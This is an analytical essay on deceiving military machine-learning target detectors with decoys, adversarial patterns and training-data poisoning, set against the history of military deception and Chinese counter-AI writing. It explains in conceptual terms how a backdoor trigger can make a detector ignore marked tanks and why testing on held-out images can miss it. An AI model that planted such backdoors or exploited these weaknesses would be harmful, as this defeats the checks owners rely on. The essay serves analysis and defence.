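# Deceiving an enemy's machine learning in war: decoys, adversarial patches, data poisoning and the law

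## How military machine learning works and where it can be misled

Armed forces use machine learning to look for targets. Machine learning is software that works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One of its main military uses is picking out vehicles, aircraft and people in drone video and satellite images. An enemy who knows this has a motive to make the software miss a real tank or report one in an empty field. Some methods, such as paint and netting, are old, while others work only on a statistical model and would barely affect a human observer. The side that trains and uses a model is called its owner here, and the side that tries to mislead it is called the deceiver, because "attacker" has a separate meaning in the law of war.

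Armies already rely heavily on such systems. The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, has over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Another official quoted there credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That figure covers every target the platform contributed to, and image recognition is only one of its many feeds. Ukraine runs its own detection software over more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026).

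### How a detector learns

In a hypothetical case, an army flies surveillance drones and wants a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and classifies them by type. It collects 100,000 images, and its staff draw a box around every vehicle and label it as a tank, truck, artillery piece or civilian car. A neighbouring country wants the detector to miss its tanks. Here the army is the owner, the neighbouring country is the deceiver, and the labelled images are the training data.

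Real image collections vary widely in size. Ukraine's holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, while *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images with some 4,100 labels. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors feed the Ukrainian collection, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, and Britain gained access to it in August 2026. The same images may therefore shape several armies' models.

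The detector is a long formula that turns pixel values into labelled boxes, using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start its output is close to noise. A training program compares each output with the staff's boxes and labels, computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this batch by batch, going through the whole collection of images many times. The owner keeps some labelled images out of training and tests the finished detector on them.

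Training does not give the model a definition of a tank. Comiter (2019) stressed in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an early policy study of the subject, that the model learns whatever pixel patterns accompany a label, and that these patterns are brittle. They work well on images like the training images but can fail on images that differ a little. If nearly all the training photographs of tanks show them on snow, the model may come to treat snow as evidence of a tank.

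Few owners train a model from scratch. Pretraining is the first round of training, on a very large general collection of images, often everyday photographs. A company or university may do this and publish the resulting model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection closer to the model's intended task. Retraining repeats or extends the process later, as new images arrive or the enemy fields new vehicles.

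*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) shows how much each stage matters. The group, from the Dutch applied research institute TNO and several European defence firms and laboratories, ran public pretrained detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway that none of the models could have seen in training. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counted if its box and the human-drawn box shared at least half of the area they covered together. The best model scored just under 30%, although it only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", not identify the type of vehicle. Fine-tuning one version of that model on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised its score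 from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views but cut it from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground-level views. Some of the low scores were artefacts, because the human-drawn boxes included the gun barrel and the models' boxes did not. Still, the group concluded that a capable military detector needs training on military images.

That conclusion matters to both sides of the invented border, because the owner must gather pictures of its neighbour's vehicles, and the neighbour can partly control how those vehicles look when photographed.

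### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

For each object it detects, the detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections, but a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the detection is correct. In the autonomous inspection missions of *SAFARI* (2026), an off-the-shelf detector gave scores below 0.6 to objects in plain view and good light, and the researchers had to accept any detection that scored above 0.12.

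That cut-off is the threshold. The owner chooses it, and the detector reports only what scores above it. Two errors follow, and their names come from radar, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a target that is not there. A missed detection, or false negative, is silence about a target that is. With P for probability, the overall error rate is

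P(error) = P(no target) × P(false alarm) + P(target) × P(miss)

Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, sometimes sharply. In a civilian example, *costream* (2025) tested wearable devices that detect falls. Lowering one method's threshold from 0.5 to 0.07 increased the share of falls it caught from about 75% to 94%, but also increased false alarms roughly tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.41 an hour.

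Targets are rare, which complicates the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms. Suppose the owner's drones send back 10,000 frames in a day and 100 of them show a tank. The error rates below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Setting | Tanks reported | Tanks missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold (25% missed, 1% false alarms) | 75 | 25 | 99 | 124 |
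| Low threshold (6% missed, 10% false alarms) | 94 | 6 | 990 | 996 |
| Detector that never reports anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When targets are rare, a detector that never reports one can make the fewest errors, yet it is worthless. An owner who judged a model by overall accuracy would hardly notice if one type of tank disappeared from its reports, which is what an enemy hiding those tanks wants. Published figures can hide as much. Ukraine's ministry says its system detects 70% of enemy targets but gives no false-alarm rate.

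The threshold determines how far a deceiver must lower an object's score. If a tank would score 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the deceiver need only reduce its score by a little more than 0.3. The system's owner can respond by lowering the threshold, but then its staff are overwhelmed by false alarms, which may also suit the deceiver. According to Comiter, one goal of such operations is to make operators lose so much faith in a system that they switch it off.

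Bad weather and unfamiliar ground can also make a detector miss objects, without any enemy deception. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers tuned a detector's thresholds on one set of road images and tested it on another. Most of its errors were objects that it failed to report. In a second experiment, on foggy scenes, correcting the detector's confidence scores made them more reliable, but fog still made it worse at placing boxes around objects. Neither method guarantees a miss rate once conditions change. So when a detector starts to miss tanks, its owner can plausibly blame the weather or unfamiliar ground, and will often be right.

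### From sensor to strike

When a drone captures an image of an enemy tank parked at the edge of a wood, the image goes to a detector on the drone or on a server. If the detector's score clears the threshold, an operator gets an alert. In Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, the object appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The platform places it on a map with radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. Combining sources this way is called fusion, and the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user then checks the label, compares the aircraft or guns within reach by time, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen.

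Sensor fusion makes deception harder, because a trick that works on a camera may do nothing to a radar. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines an explosive drone boat disguised as a harmless vessel. Its method compares the camera's class label with the radar track and flags a "pleasure boat" that moves like a weapon. In replayed encounters, the combined check raised false alarms on 4.9% of traffic overall but on 12.3% of recreational boats, the class that a fast disguised craft would imitate. Some alerts also came too late to give any warning time. Combining sightings over time makes deception harder too. *SAFARI* adds up repeated weak sightings of the same object, so a stray false alarm fades and a real target with low scores eventually registers unless the deceiver keeps its score down frame after frame.

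People review the software's suggestions, but they may not do so carefully. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) begins by quoting Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander, who said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also describes an American exercise in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of 2,000 from 2003, which leaves each person with far more to review. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, includes one officer's account of approving the software's suggestions in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Maven's early days in Somalia, more than half of the detections were wrong, though during one raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

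Human review catches false detections much better than missed ones. A reviewer can reject a box drawn around a haystack, but a tank that scores 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5 gets no box, so there is nothing to reject. The only safeguard is then somebody who happens to be watching the raw video. Maven exists largely because nobody was watching it, and CSIS describes drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan that sometimes went entirely unreviewed. A neighbour that hides its tanks from the detector therefore also hides them from the reviewer, unless another sensor reveals them.

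Some weapons act on a model's output without a person reviewing it. In one common arrangement that Ukraine's ministry describes, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In another, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, finds a target and acts on it. The ministry says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (2026) that it aims to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

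### Two openings for a deceiver

The deceiver can act on what reaches the sensor now, or on what the model learned earlier. In the invented case, the neighbour might hide its tanks under nets, put out dummies to draw attention away from them, or cover them with a printed pattern that a computer has tuned to lower the detector's scores for them. This is evasion, which leaves the owner's model unchanged. Long before any fighting, the neighbour might instead slip altered pictures or false labels into the 100,000 training pictures, so that the finished detector ignores any tank with a certain mark on its turret. This is data poisoning, and the hidden response to the mark is a backdoor.

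Pretraining widens the second opening, because the owner in the example may have guarded its own images well and still have started from a model that strangers trained on pictures it never saw. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, also at TNO, write that building a military detector without public models or datasets is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Smith and Ingram warn about models from public repositories and note that one such site was hosting more than 100 malicious models in early 2024. Those models carried ordinary malware, so they are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a military detector.

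An intruder on the owner's network could also tamper with the model directly. Smith and Ingram think that hacking is often the more practical method for a deceiver who has access, and that many laboratory methods of evasion may fail under real conditions. The TNO group doubts that a deceiver would get such access, since armies guard their cameras and data closely, so it concentrates on printed patterns carried into the field.

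Comiter compares attacks on machine learning with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in England in 1944. The decoys had to look like tanks because German analysts knew what a tank looked like, but a well-placed pattern can fool a detector without looking like a tank. More importantly, doubts about a detector are harder to investigate. A commander can ask an analyst why a grey shape counts as a tank, weigh the answer, and retrain or replace the analyst. A detector's output is harder to explain because it comes from millions of parameters, none of which stands for "turret". In 2019 Comiter called such models black boxes and thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell a sabotaged one from one that was merely doing badly. Researchers have since built tools to look for tampering, including *AutoDetect*.

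Checking the training data is a limited safeguard against a backdoor. At ten seconds an image, one person could look through the owner's 100,000 pictures in about seven working weeks. A collection the size of Ukraine's would take the same person some seven years, and they could still miss a picture that looks ordinary but trains the detector to make a mistake. Testing the finished detector on images held back from training can also miss the backdoor. If none of those images shows the mark on the turret, a detector with the backdoor can score as well as one without it. Unlike two analysts, who may disagree about a photograph, all the drones in the owner's fleet carry the same model and so have the same fault.

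## Military deception: camouflage, decoys and false stories

Armies misled each other's scouts and analysts long before computers analysed photographs, and staff officers have turned that experience into rules. In the invented border case, the neighbour could still follow most of these rules when it sets out dummy tanks to draw the owner's drones, but the rules assume that a person will see the dummies and form a belief based on them.

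### A target who believes and acts

The fullest public statement of U.S. rules on military deception is *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), an Army field manual for staff planners. The Pentagon restricts access to the 2017 manual that all its services share, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the Army's came out. The Army defines military deception as "actions executed to deliberately mislead" an enemy's decision-makers, so that the enemy acts, or fails to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission.

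A planner starts with what the enemy should do and works backwards. The Army's sample objective is to make the enemy keep its armoured reserve away from one line of advance until 36 hours into the attack. The target is the officer with the authority to move the reserve. The planner works out what that officer would have to believe to leave it where it is, and only then chooses false signs that might produce that belief. If the officer believes the story but moves the reserve anyway, the deception has failed.

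False signs reach the target through what the Army calls conduits, such as reconnaissance aircraft, spies and newspapers. The Army warns planners that enemy reconnaissance is "normally not the target" but a way of reaching one. A filter is any point on a conduit that combines or slants information. A detector like those in Maven fits this scheme quite well, as a filter between a drone and an officer.

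Deception can make the target less certain or more certain. Ambiguity-increasing deception offers several plausible stories at once, so that the enemy commander hesitates or spreads the force too thin. The Army recommends it against commanders who avoid risk. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the enemy "especially certain and very wrong". It is suited to use against strong-minded commanders, but it is harder to plan because the deceiver must know a great deal about how the enemy collects and weighs information. In the border case, scattering 30 dummies among ten real tanks would leave the owner's staff unsure what to strike. Placing a whole dummy brigade at the wrong end of the border, and hiding the real one well, would convince them that the real brigade was at that end.

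Camouflage makes a thing blend in with its surroundings, whereas a decoy is an imitation meant to be noticed. The law restricts imitation of some things, such as ambulances. A feint is an attack that makes contact with the enemy to mislead them about where or when the main attack will come. Against a detector, camouflage is meant to cause missed detections and decoys are meant to cause false alarms. A feint can mislead a commander even if the detector makes no errors, because the tanks are real and the deception concerns only their purpose.

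### Magruder's principle and Jones's dilemma

Magruder's principle, one of the two Army planning maxims that matter most here, is that it is easier to keep a target believing something than to change the target's mind. It is named after John Magruder, a general in the American Civil War who had to slow George McClellan's much larger army on its way to Richmond. McClellan already believed he was outnumbered, and Magruder encouraged that belief.

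A deceiver can also create an expectation and then exploit it. In February 1942 three German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen*, escaped from the French port of Brest under cover of radar jamming. The jamming did not alert the British because the Germans had been jamming their stations at the same time every day, and the operators had come to blame the atmosphere. The owner of a tank detector makes much the same mistake by blaming the weather for misses that an enemy caused.

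Magruder's principle, that it is easier to reinforce an enemy's existing belief than to change it, has a rough counterpart for detectors. A detector labels a dummy as the real object if the dummy reproduces the patterns in its training images. A deceiver who knows what the owner photographed for the training set therefore has some idea of which dummies the detector will mislabel.

The second maxim, Jones's dilemma, comes from R. V. Jones, a British professor who worked on scientific intelligence. It holds that deception gets harder as the enemy gains more channels for checking the truth, but each channel the deceiver corrupts makes the false story more convincing. The deceiver therefore has to decide which channels to block and which to leave open and feed with false information.

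Sensor fusion gives the owner more channels, and how much it helps depends on how the owner combines them. Suppose the owner watches a field with a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar, and the neighbour can independently fool each one 60% of the time. The neighbour then has about a 22% chance of fooling all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and about a 94% chance of fooling at least one (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

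| Owner reports a tank when | Dummy tank passes as real | Real tank escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects one | 60% | 60% |
| all three sensors detect one | 22% | 94% |
| any of the three detects one | 94% | 22% |
| at least two of the three detect one | 65% | 65% |

A rule that rejects more decoys therefore also misses more camouflaged tanks, and vice versa. Majority voting helps only if the deceiver fools each sensor less than half the time. If the deceiver fools each sensor 30% of the time, two-out-of-three voting would cut the success rate to 22% for both dummies and hidden tanks. Real fusion software weighs evidence more finely, but it has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

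The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. A plastic tank with a heater and a radio transmitter inside is designed to fool all three sensors at once, and if it succeeds, their agreement makes the owner more confident in the mistake. Two drones that carry the same detector also provide little independent evidence, because they are likely to make the same errors.

### Fortitude: a human target and good feedback

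Operation Fortitude, the cover plan for the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, is the model case for the doctrine. The Allies knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers expected a landing near Calais, where the crossing was shorter and Allied air cover was better. Germany's own plan to invade England had used the same route in reverse. The Allies needed only to reinforce this expectation, so they set out inflatable Sherman tanks, dummy landing craft and fake aircraft in southeast England, according to Finabel (2025), a Brussels body that promotes cooperation between European armies.

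The Allies also sent false information through other channels. The British had caught all the known German agents in the country and could use them to send false reports, but they saved them for the invasion, much as they held back Window, the foil strips that swamped radar. The Allies could also check whether the deception was working through ULTRA, their secret reading of coded German messages. They learned that German troops were staying in Norway and concluded that it was. Troops may stay in place for other reasons, but few deceivers have been able to read so many of their target's messages.

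Every channel in Fortitude relied on deceiving people. German analysts could mistake a rubber tank in a photograph for a real one, but the deception had no effect until officers believed the story and kept their divisions in place.

### Igloo White: a partly automated chain

In the late 1960s the US Air Force built Igloo White, a largely automated system meant to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the roads, most of which detected either sound or ground vibration. Each string of sensors sent its signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a centre in Thailand. Two of the most powerful IBM computers then available collated the signals for analysts, who worked out how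 fast a convoy was moving and where it would be next. Strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes.

Strikes based on the ground sensors alone did not require anyone to see a truck. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors indicated a zone rather than a point, so aircraft covered the zone with area weapons. The process was not fully automatic, because analysts had to distinguish trucks from wind, thunder and frogs, and crews on the early relay aircraft could listen to the microphones.

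The evidence is thin for an often repeated story that the North Vietnamese fooled the system with animals and buckets of urine. The magazine reports that they drove animals up the trail and hung the buckets in trees, presumably to fool the "people sniffer", a sensor that detected sweat and urine by their chemistry, but it names no source for either trick. *Tales from the Ho Chi Minh Trail*, a hobbyist's website, passes on similar accounts as "stories". An official Air Force history, Caine's *Igloo White* (1970), offers some contrary evidence. It cites an Air Force study in which truck counts from the sensors came "amazingly close" to what airborne observers saw. However, the Air Force was evaluating its own system, and the comparison could expose false trucks only where an observer was looking. The North Vietnamese plausibly tried to fool the sensors, but these sources do not establish that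 they succeeded.

The dispute over the programme's results was about how many trucks it had destroyed. The Air Force claimed 20,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%. However, the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. Neither side's figures separate the trucks found by sensors from those aircrews found on their own. The programme clearly failed in 1972, without any need for deception, when North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected. Whole branches of the trail had no sensors.

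### Kosovo: counting what the bombs hit

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 left much better records, although the observers were mostly pilots. For 78 days NATO aircraft bombed targets including Serbian forces in Kosovo, while those forces hid their armour and put out decoys. *Disjointed War*, by the American research institute RAND, compares three very different counts of the damage that appeared afterwards.

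| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The columns measure slightly different things. NATO counted successful strikes, while *Newsweek* used data from a team that had searched for wrecks. *The Independent*, a British newspaper, gave NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO found 26 wrecks and judged another 67 strikes successful based on several sources, for a total of 93. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 60 could not be confirmed, and nine had hit decoys.

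On those figures, 5% of the strikes hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike had also hit a decoy, the share would be 38%. The true share may be higher still, because NATO confirmed a hit using two sources from a list that included the pilot's mission report, cockpit video and interviews with the airborne controllers who directed strikes. A good dummy would look like a tank in all of these sources, so agreement between two of them was not independent confirmation.

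NATO thought there were few wrecks because the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away. RAND doubted this because the inspection team found no drag marks, Yugoslavia had few heavy transporters, and crews seemed to have little reason to risk air attack to recover scrap. Yugoslavia's declared tank numbers under an arms-control agreement fell only from 1,025 to 1,016 over the year, though RAND did not treat the declarations as proof. It judged the damage "relatively modest". *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defends NATO's method on the grounds that 200 people worked on it around the clock for nine weeks and left out 60 probable hits. *Newsweek* replied in the same magazine that Air Force documents supported only 77 of the 93 tank hits NATO claimed, and that the other 16 came from reclassifying repeated hits.

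The decoys were crude. The Independent described Serbian dummy tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting, 300 metres from a real one, that NATO "destroyed" many times. It reported that the log tanks took many more hits than the real ones. This is hard to reconcile with NATO's figure of nine, and the evidence does not show which is closer to the truth.

Haun, an American pilot who flew 28 missions over Kosovo, reports in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that he saw more and more decoys as the war went on. In 2010 he went back to six of the places he had bombed and asked villagers about the strikes. Where he had seen the target clearly, their accounts matched his mission reports. The exception was a long metal building that he had taken for a tank shelter because of heavy tracks in the mud and empty earthworks nearby. Unexploded bombs kept him away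 from the areas where the Serbs had put most of their decoys, so he learned little about them.

Haun also thinks that counting tanks was the wrong test, because a tank that stays hidden is not fighting. But the Serbs did not need tanks to expel Kosovo's Albanians. They drove from village to village in stolen civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred it from attacking, and the expulsions continued. Decoys also explain little of the armour's survival. Cloud, woods, villages, slow targeting and the pilots' altitude all protected it, and nobody has been able to separate their effects.

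### Ukraine: cheap decoys and uncertain machines

Russia's war on Ukraine has brought decoys back in large numbers. Russia mixes two kinds of unarmed drone, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, with its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a small device that reflects radar waves strongly, so that a light drone gives an echo much like an armed one. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites press reports that decoys make up half of all the drones in these attacks. Maurin, who has served in Ukraine, founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in them.

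He puts the price of a Russian decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 100 times the decoy's price. Cheaper interceptors reverse the imbalance, since Russia loses more money than Ukraine if a single $2,500 Ukrainian Sting drone brings down a $10,000 decoy. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear out Russian air defences.

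These drones can work even if the defender believes nothing false. Suppose the defender knows that exactly half the drones are unarmed but cannot tell which. Half of its $1 million missiles will be wasted on unarmed drones, but firing at every drone is still worthwhile if an armed one would do more than $2 million of damage. The defender therefore runs down its stock of missiles even though it has judged the odds correctly. This is almost purely ambiguity-increasing deception, and it would work even on a computer that calculated the odds perfectly.

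Ground decoys have become more elaborate since the log tanks of Kosovo. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that Russia has imported some €110 million worth of aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and guns whose customs code points to plastic sheeting, mostly from China. The inflatables imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles, can fool radar, and are meant to lure Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. The customs data do not show how often they succeed. In December 2026 Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a simpler method, in which Russian forces leave a dummy launcher in plain view near a real one that is much better hidden.

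In November 2026 Russian troops put mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied territory to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel the footage came from, called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets on their own, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The pictures show the mannequins, but the channel is guessing at their purpose. They may be meant to fool human drone pilots, or both pilots and AI. War on the Rocks recounts that early in the war, Ukrainian dummies in a trench south of Kharkiv drew fire from Russian tanks. Militarnyi does not report that any drone attacked one of the roadside mannequins.

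Maurin's own experience shows that evidence of whether a deception worked can be much clearer when the target is human. In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk, he did not know whether his side still held a certain trench. He radioed for help as if he were inside it, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker, apparently with a prisoner, to search the trench. The Russians had believed the call enough to check it, which revealed that they held the position.

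He argues that deception should now aim at the whole automated chain of sensing, classifying and deciding, as well as at the commander. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He hypothesizes that a new kind of decoy will work best when the enemy first meets it, since a model trained on confirmed fakes can learn to label them. He also hypothesizes that a decoy may use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it.

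### Whether a machine can be deceived

On a strict reading of the Army's definition, a detector cannot be deceived, because deception aims to create a belief in an officer's mind and a detector has only a score and a threshold. If a dummy pushes the score over the threshold and the alert misleads an officer, the officer is deceived and the detector is a conduit. If a drone attacks the dummy with no officer involved, then on this reading the drone has malfunctioned in a way the enemy arranged, much as a mine does when a roller sets it off. The strict reading is also useful in practice, because Magruder's principle works on hopes, pride and fear of looking foolish, and a planner who assumes a detector has these will plan badly.

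The same manual can also be used to argue that machines can be deceived. The Army says a decoy may "deceive enemy surveillance devices", and its electromagnetic deception can send misleading information to enemy weapons as well as to the enemy. It also stresses that belief is only a step towards action. If an army has handed the decision to a model and the model then wastes a missile on a plastic tank, that army has acted against its own interests because of something false, which is the result the definition requires. Other writers have dropped the requirement of belief. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that the US Marine Corps calls deception "a deliberate distortion of reality imposed on another". *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) includes deceiving "the machines that humans rely on".

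The strict reading is right about systems like Maven, where a person reads the output and the doctrine applies as written. It is less convincing for a weapon that picks its own targets. Whoever launched the weapon believed it would attack real tanks, and the dummy makes that belief false without having caused it. The usual definition covers the purpose of the act but not the way it works. "Deceiving" a drone is a fair shorthand for this, as long as planners remember what has changed. They can no longer read a general's messages to find out whether the deception is working. If they can get a similar detector, though, they can test the decoy on it many times before using it, which was impossible with a human commander.

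## Counter-AI warfare in Chinese, American and allied military writing

Other writers share Maurin's aim of deceiving an enemy's automated sensing and classification as well as its commander. Counter-AI warfare is military action that targets an enemy's AI (its data, algorithms and computers). Chinese, American, Australian and Taiwanese authors have written in favour of it. Most of their texts are essays, though foreign readers often mistake them for plans.

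### What sets it apart

Electronic warfare works on the radio spectrum, for example by jamming the link between a drone and its operator. A cyber operation works on computers and networks, by stealing, altering or blocking access to their data. Military deception, as the US Army defines it, works on a decision-maker's beliefs. Counter-AI warfare is defined by its target, the enemy's AI, so it can use any of these methods. If the neighbour in the border case hacks the owner's server and relabels tanks as lorries in the training pictures, it has carried out a cyber operation for a counter-AI purpose.

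A rough test is whether the act would still be useful if the owner replaced its model with human analysts. Jamming and a good plastic tank would still be useful, but the false labels would achieve nothing because no model would train on them.

The line between counter-AI warfare and electronic warfare is especially blurred. Chinascope, a website that summarises the Chinese press in English, covers a January 2026 *People's Daily* article on AI-run electronic warfare, which can make opponents waste fire on decoys while real forces move through gaps in the defences. In this case the deceiver uses the AI, and the deception could work on an opponent that had no AI.

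### The Chinese triad

Contributors to *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), were discussing the weaknesses of military AI well before 2025. One contributor to its Military Forum page listed among the dangers of using AI in war that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when given poisoned data (PLA Daily, 2020). The contributor added that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war.

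A year later, another article on that page, in PLA Daily (2021), used the Normandy landings as an example of "data deception". For every aircraft the Allies sent to reconnoitre Normandy, they sent two to the Calais area, with the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A model that counted each sortie as equal evidence of the landing site would have given Calais a two-in-three probability. The contributor predicted that data deception would spread from people to machines, and advised officers to collect information from many sources and check it repeatedly. Both articles are mainly warnings to Chinese officers about what not to trust.

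The best-known scheme appeared in May 2025 in a *PLA Daily* series on "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's word for war built around AI. Singer and Graham summarise it in English in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Defense One, 2025). The scheme divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. The border-case examples and the last column below are additions to their summary.

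| Part | Methods in the summary | Border-case example | Worth doing against human analysts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-data | Junk data, corrupted examples, coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle | Tanks give off the heat and engine vibration of lorries | Disguise yes, corrupted training examples no |
| Counter-algorithm | Crafted inputs and logic tricks that exploit a model's weak spots | A search drone keeps circling over false leads | Seldom |
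| Counter-computing | Strikes on data centres and links, or floods of electromagnetic noise | A missile hits the server that runs the detector | Partly, since analysts also need links and computers |

The "reward" signals mentioned in the summary are numerical scores that some models learn to collect by trial and error. The search drone, for example, might earn points for inspecting places where a launcher could be. A deceiver who knows this can scatter faint but promising signs of a launcher, so that the drone keeps collecting points and never reaches the real one.

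Much of the triad is therefore older than AI. Armies have long disguised vehicles, bombed headquarters and jammed radios. The new part is fairly small, consisting of corrupted training data, inputs crafted against a particular model, and hidden backdoors. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that includes all of these among its "soft-kill" techniques. In their account of the 2025 scheme, however, "soft-kill" means flooding the enemy's computers with noise. If Chinese military authors have not settled what their terms mean, they are probably still developing the idea.

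### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

Defense One, which gives no date, describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force fired at night on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had filled the range with decoy guns and with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them, and the shots revealed where Blue's guns were.

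Red's decoys made Blue waste shells and give away its positions. The exposure probably mattered more, because Blue's losses came from the return fire. Soldiers have long used dummy guns this way, and the account does not show that the AI made any difference. To show that, Red would need to know how many false targets Blue's software proposed, how many of those Blue's officers rejected, and how a Blue force without the software did against the same decoys. The account gives none of these numbers. It is also a second-hand report of an exercise, and the controllers who decide what counts as destroyed work for the same army as both sides.

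### Commentary read as policy

Singer and Graham write that the PLA "is teaching troops to fight the model as much as the soldier", but this may treat newspaper commentary as policy. The 2020 Military Forum page carries a heading that translates roughly as "contending views", which marks it as debate rather than orders. Some of the evidence that the PLA is already acting on the triad instead shows Chinese forces preparing to see through deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and a 2024 study worked out how underwater vehicles could ignore acoustic decoys. The article also lists Chinese companies that sell camouflage nets, inflatable radar vehicles and jamming simulators, but armies bought such equipment before machine learning detectors existed.

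Other Western readings rest on similarly thin evidence. In *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics* (Defense Priorities, 2025), the China specialist Lyle Goldstein says the PLA has been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". He was commenting on a published illustration of the concept and on five years of Chinese discussion.

*PLA Daily* is an official military newspaper, and it has published essays on counter-AI warfare repeatedly over at least five years. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines requests for proposals, in which the PLA asks suppliers to bid for work. These include requests for AI that supports targeting and for technologies to detect US naval assets. They are better evidence of what the PLA wants, because a tender commits an army to more than an essay does. But they concern China's own AI, so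 while they show that the PLA takes military AI seriously, they do not establish whether it has developed ways to mislead other countries' AI.

A companion study, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, supports the sceptic. The Chinese experts it covers worry about the PLA's data collection, sensors, testing standards and ability to build trustworthy AI. Officers with those worries have good reason to write about poisoned data even if they have no plan to poison any. These sources therefore do not establish that the PLA has a settled training programme in counter-AI warfare. They support only the weaker claim that Chinese officers are working on the problem and that their official newspaper discusses it. RAND (2026) reviews the PLA's AI modernisation up to mid-2025, but it also relies on open PLA publications and statements, so it cannot settle the matter either.

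### American guidance, proposals and test programmes

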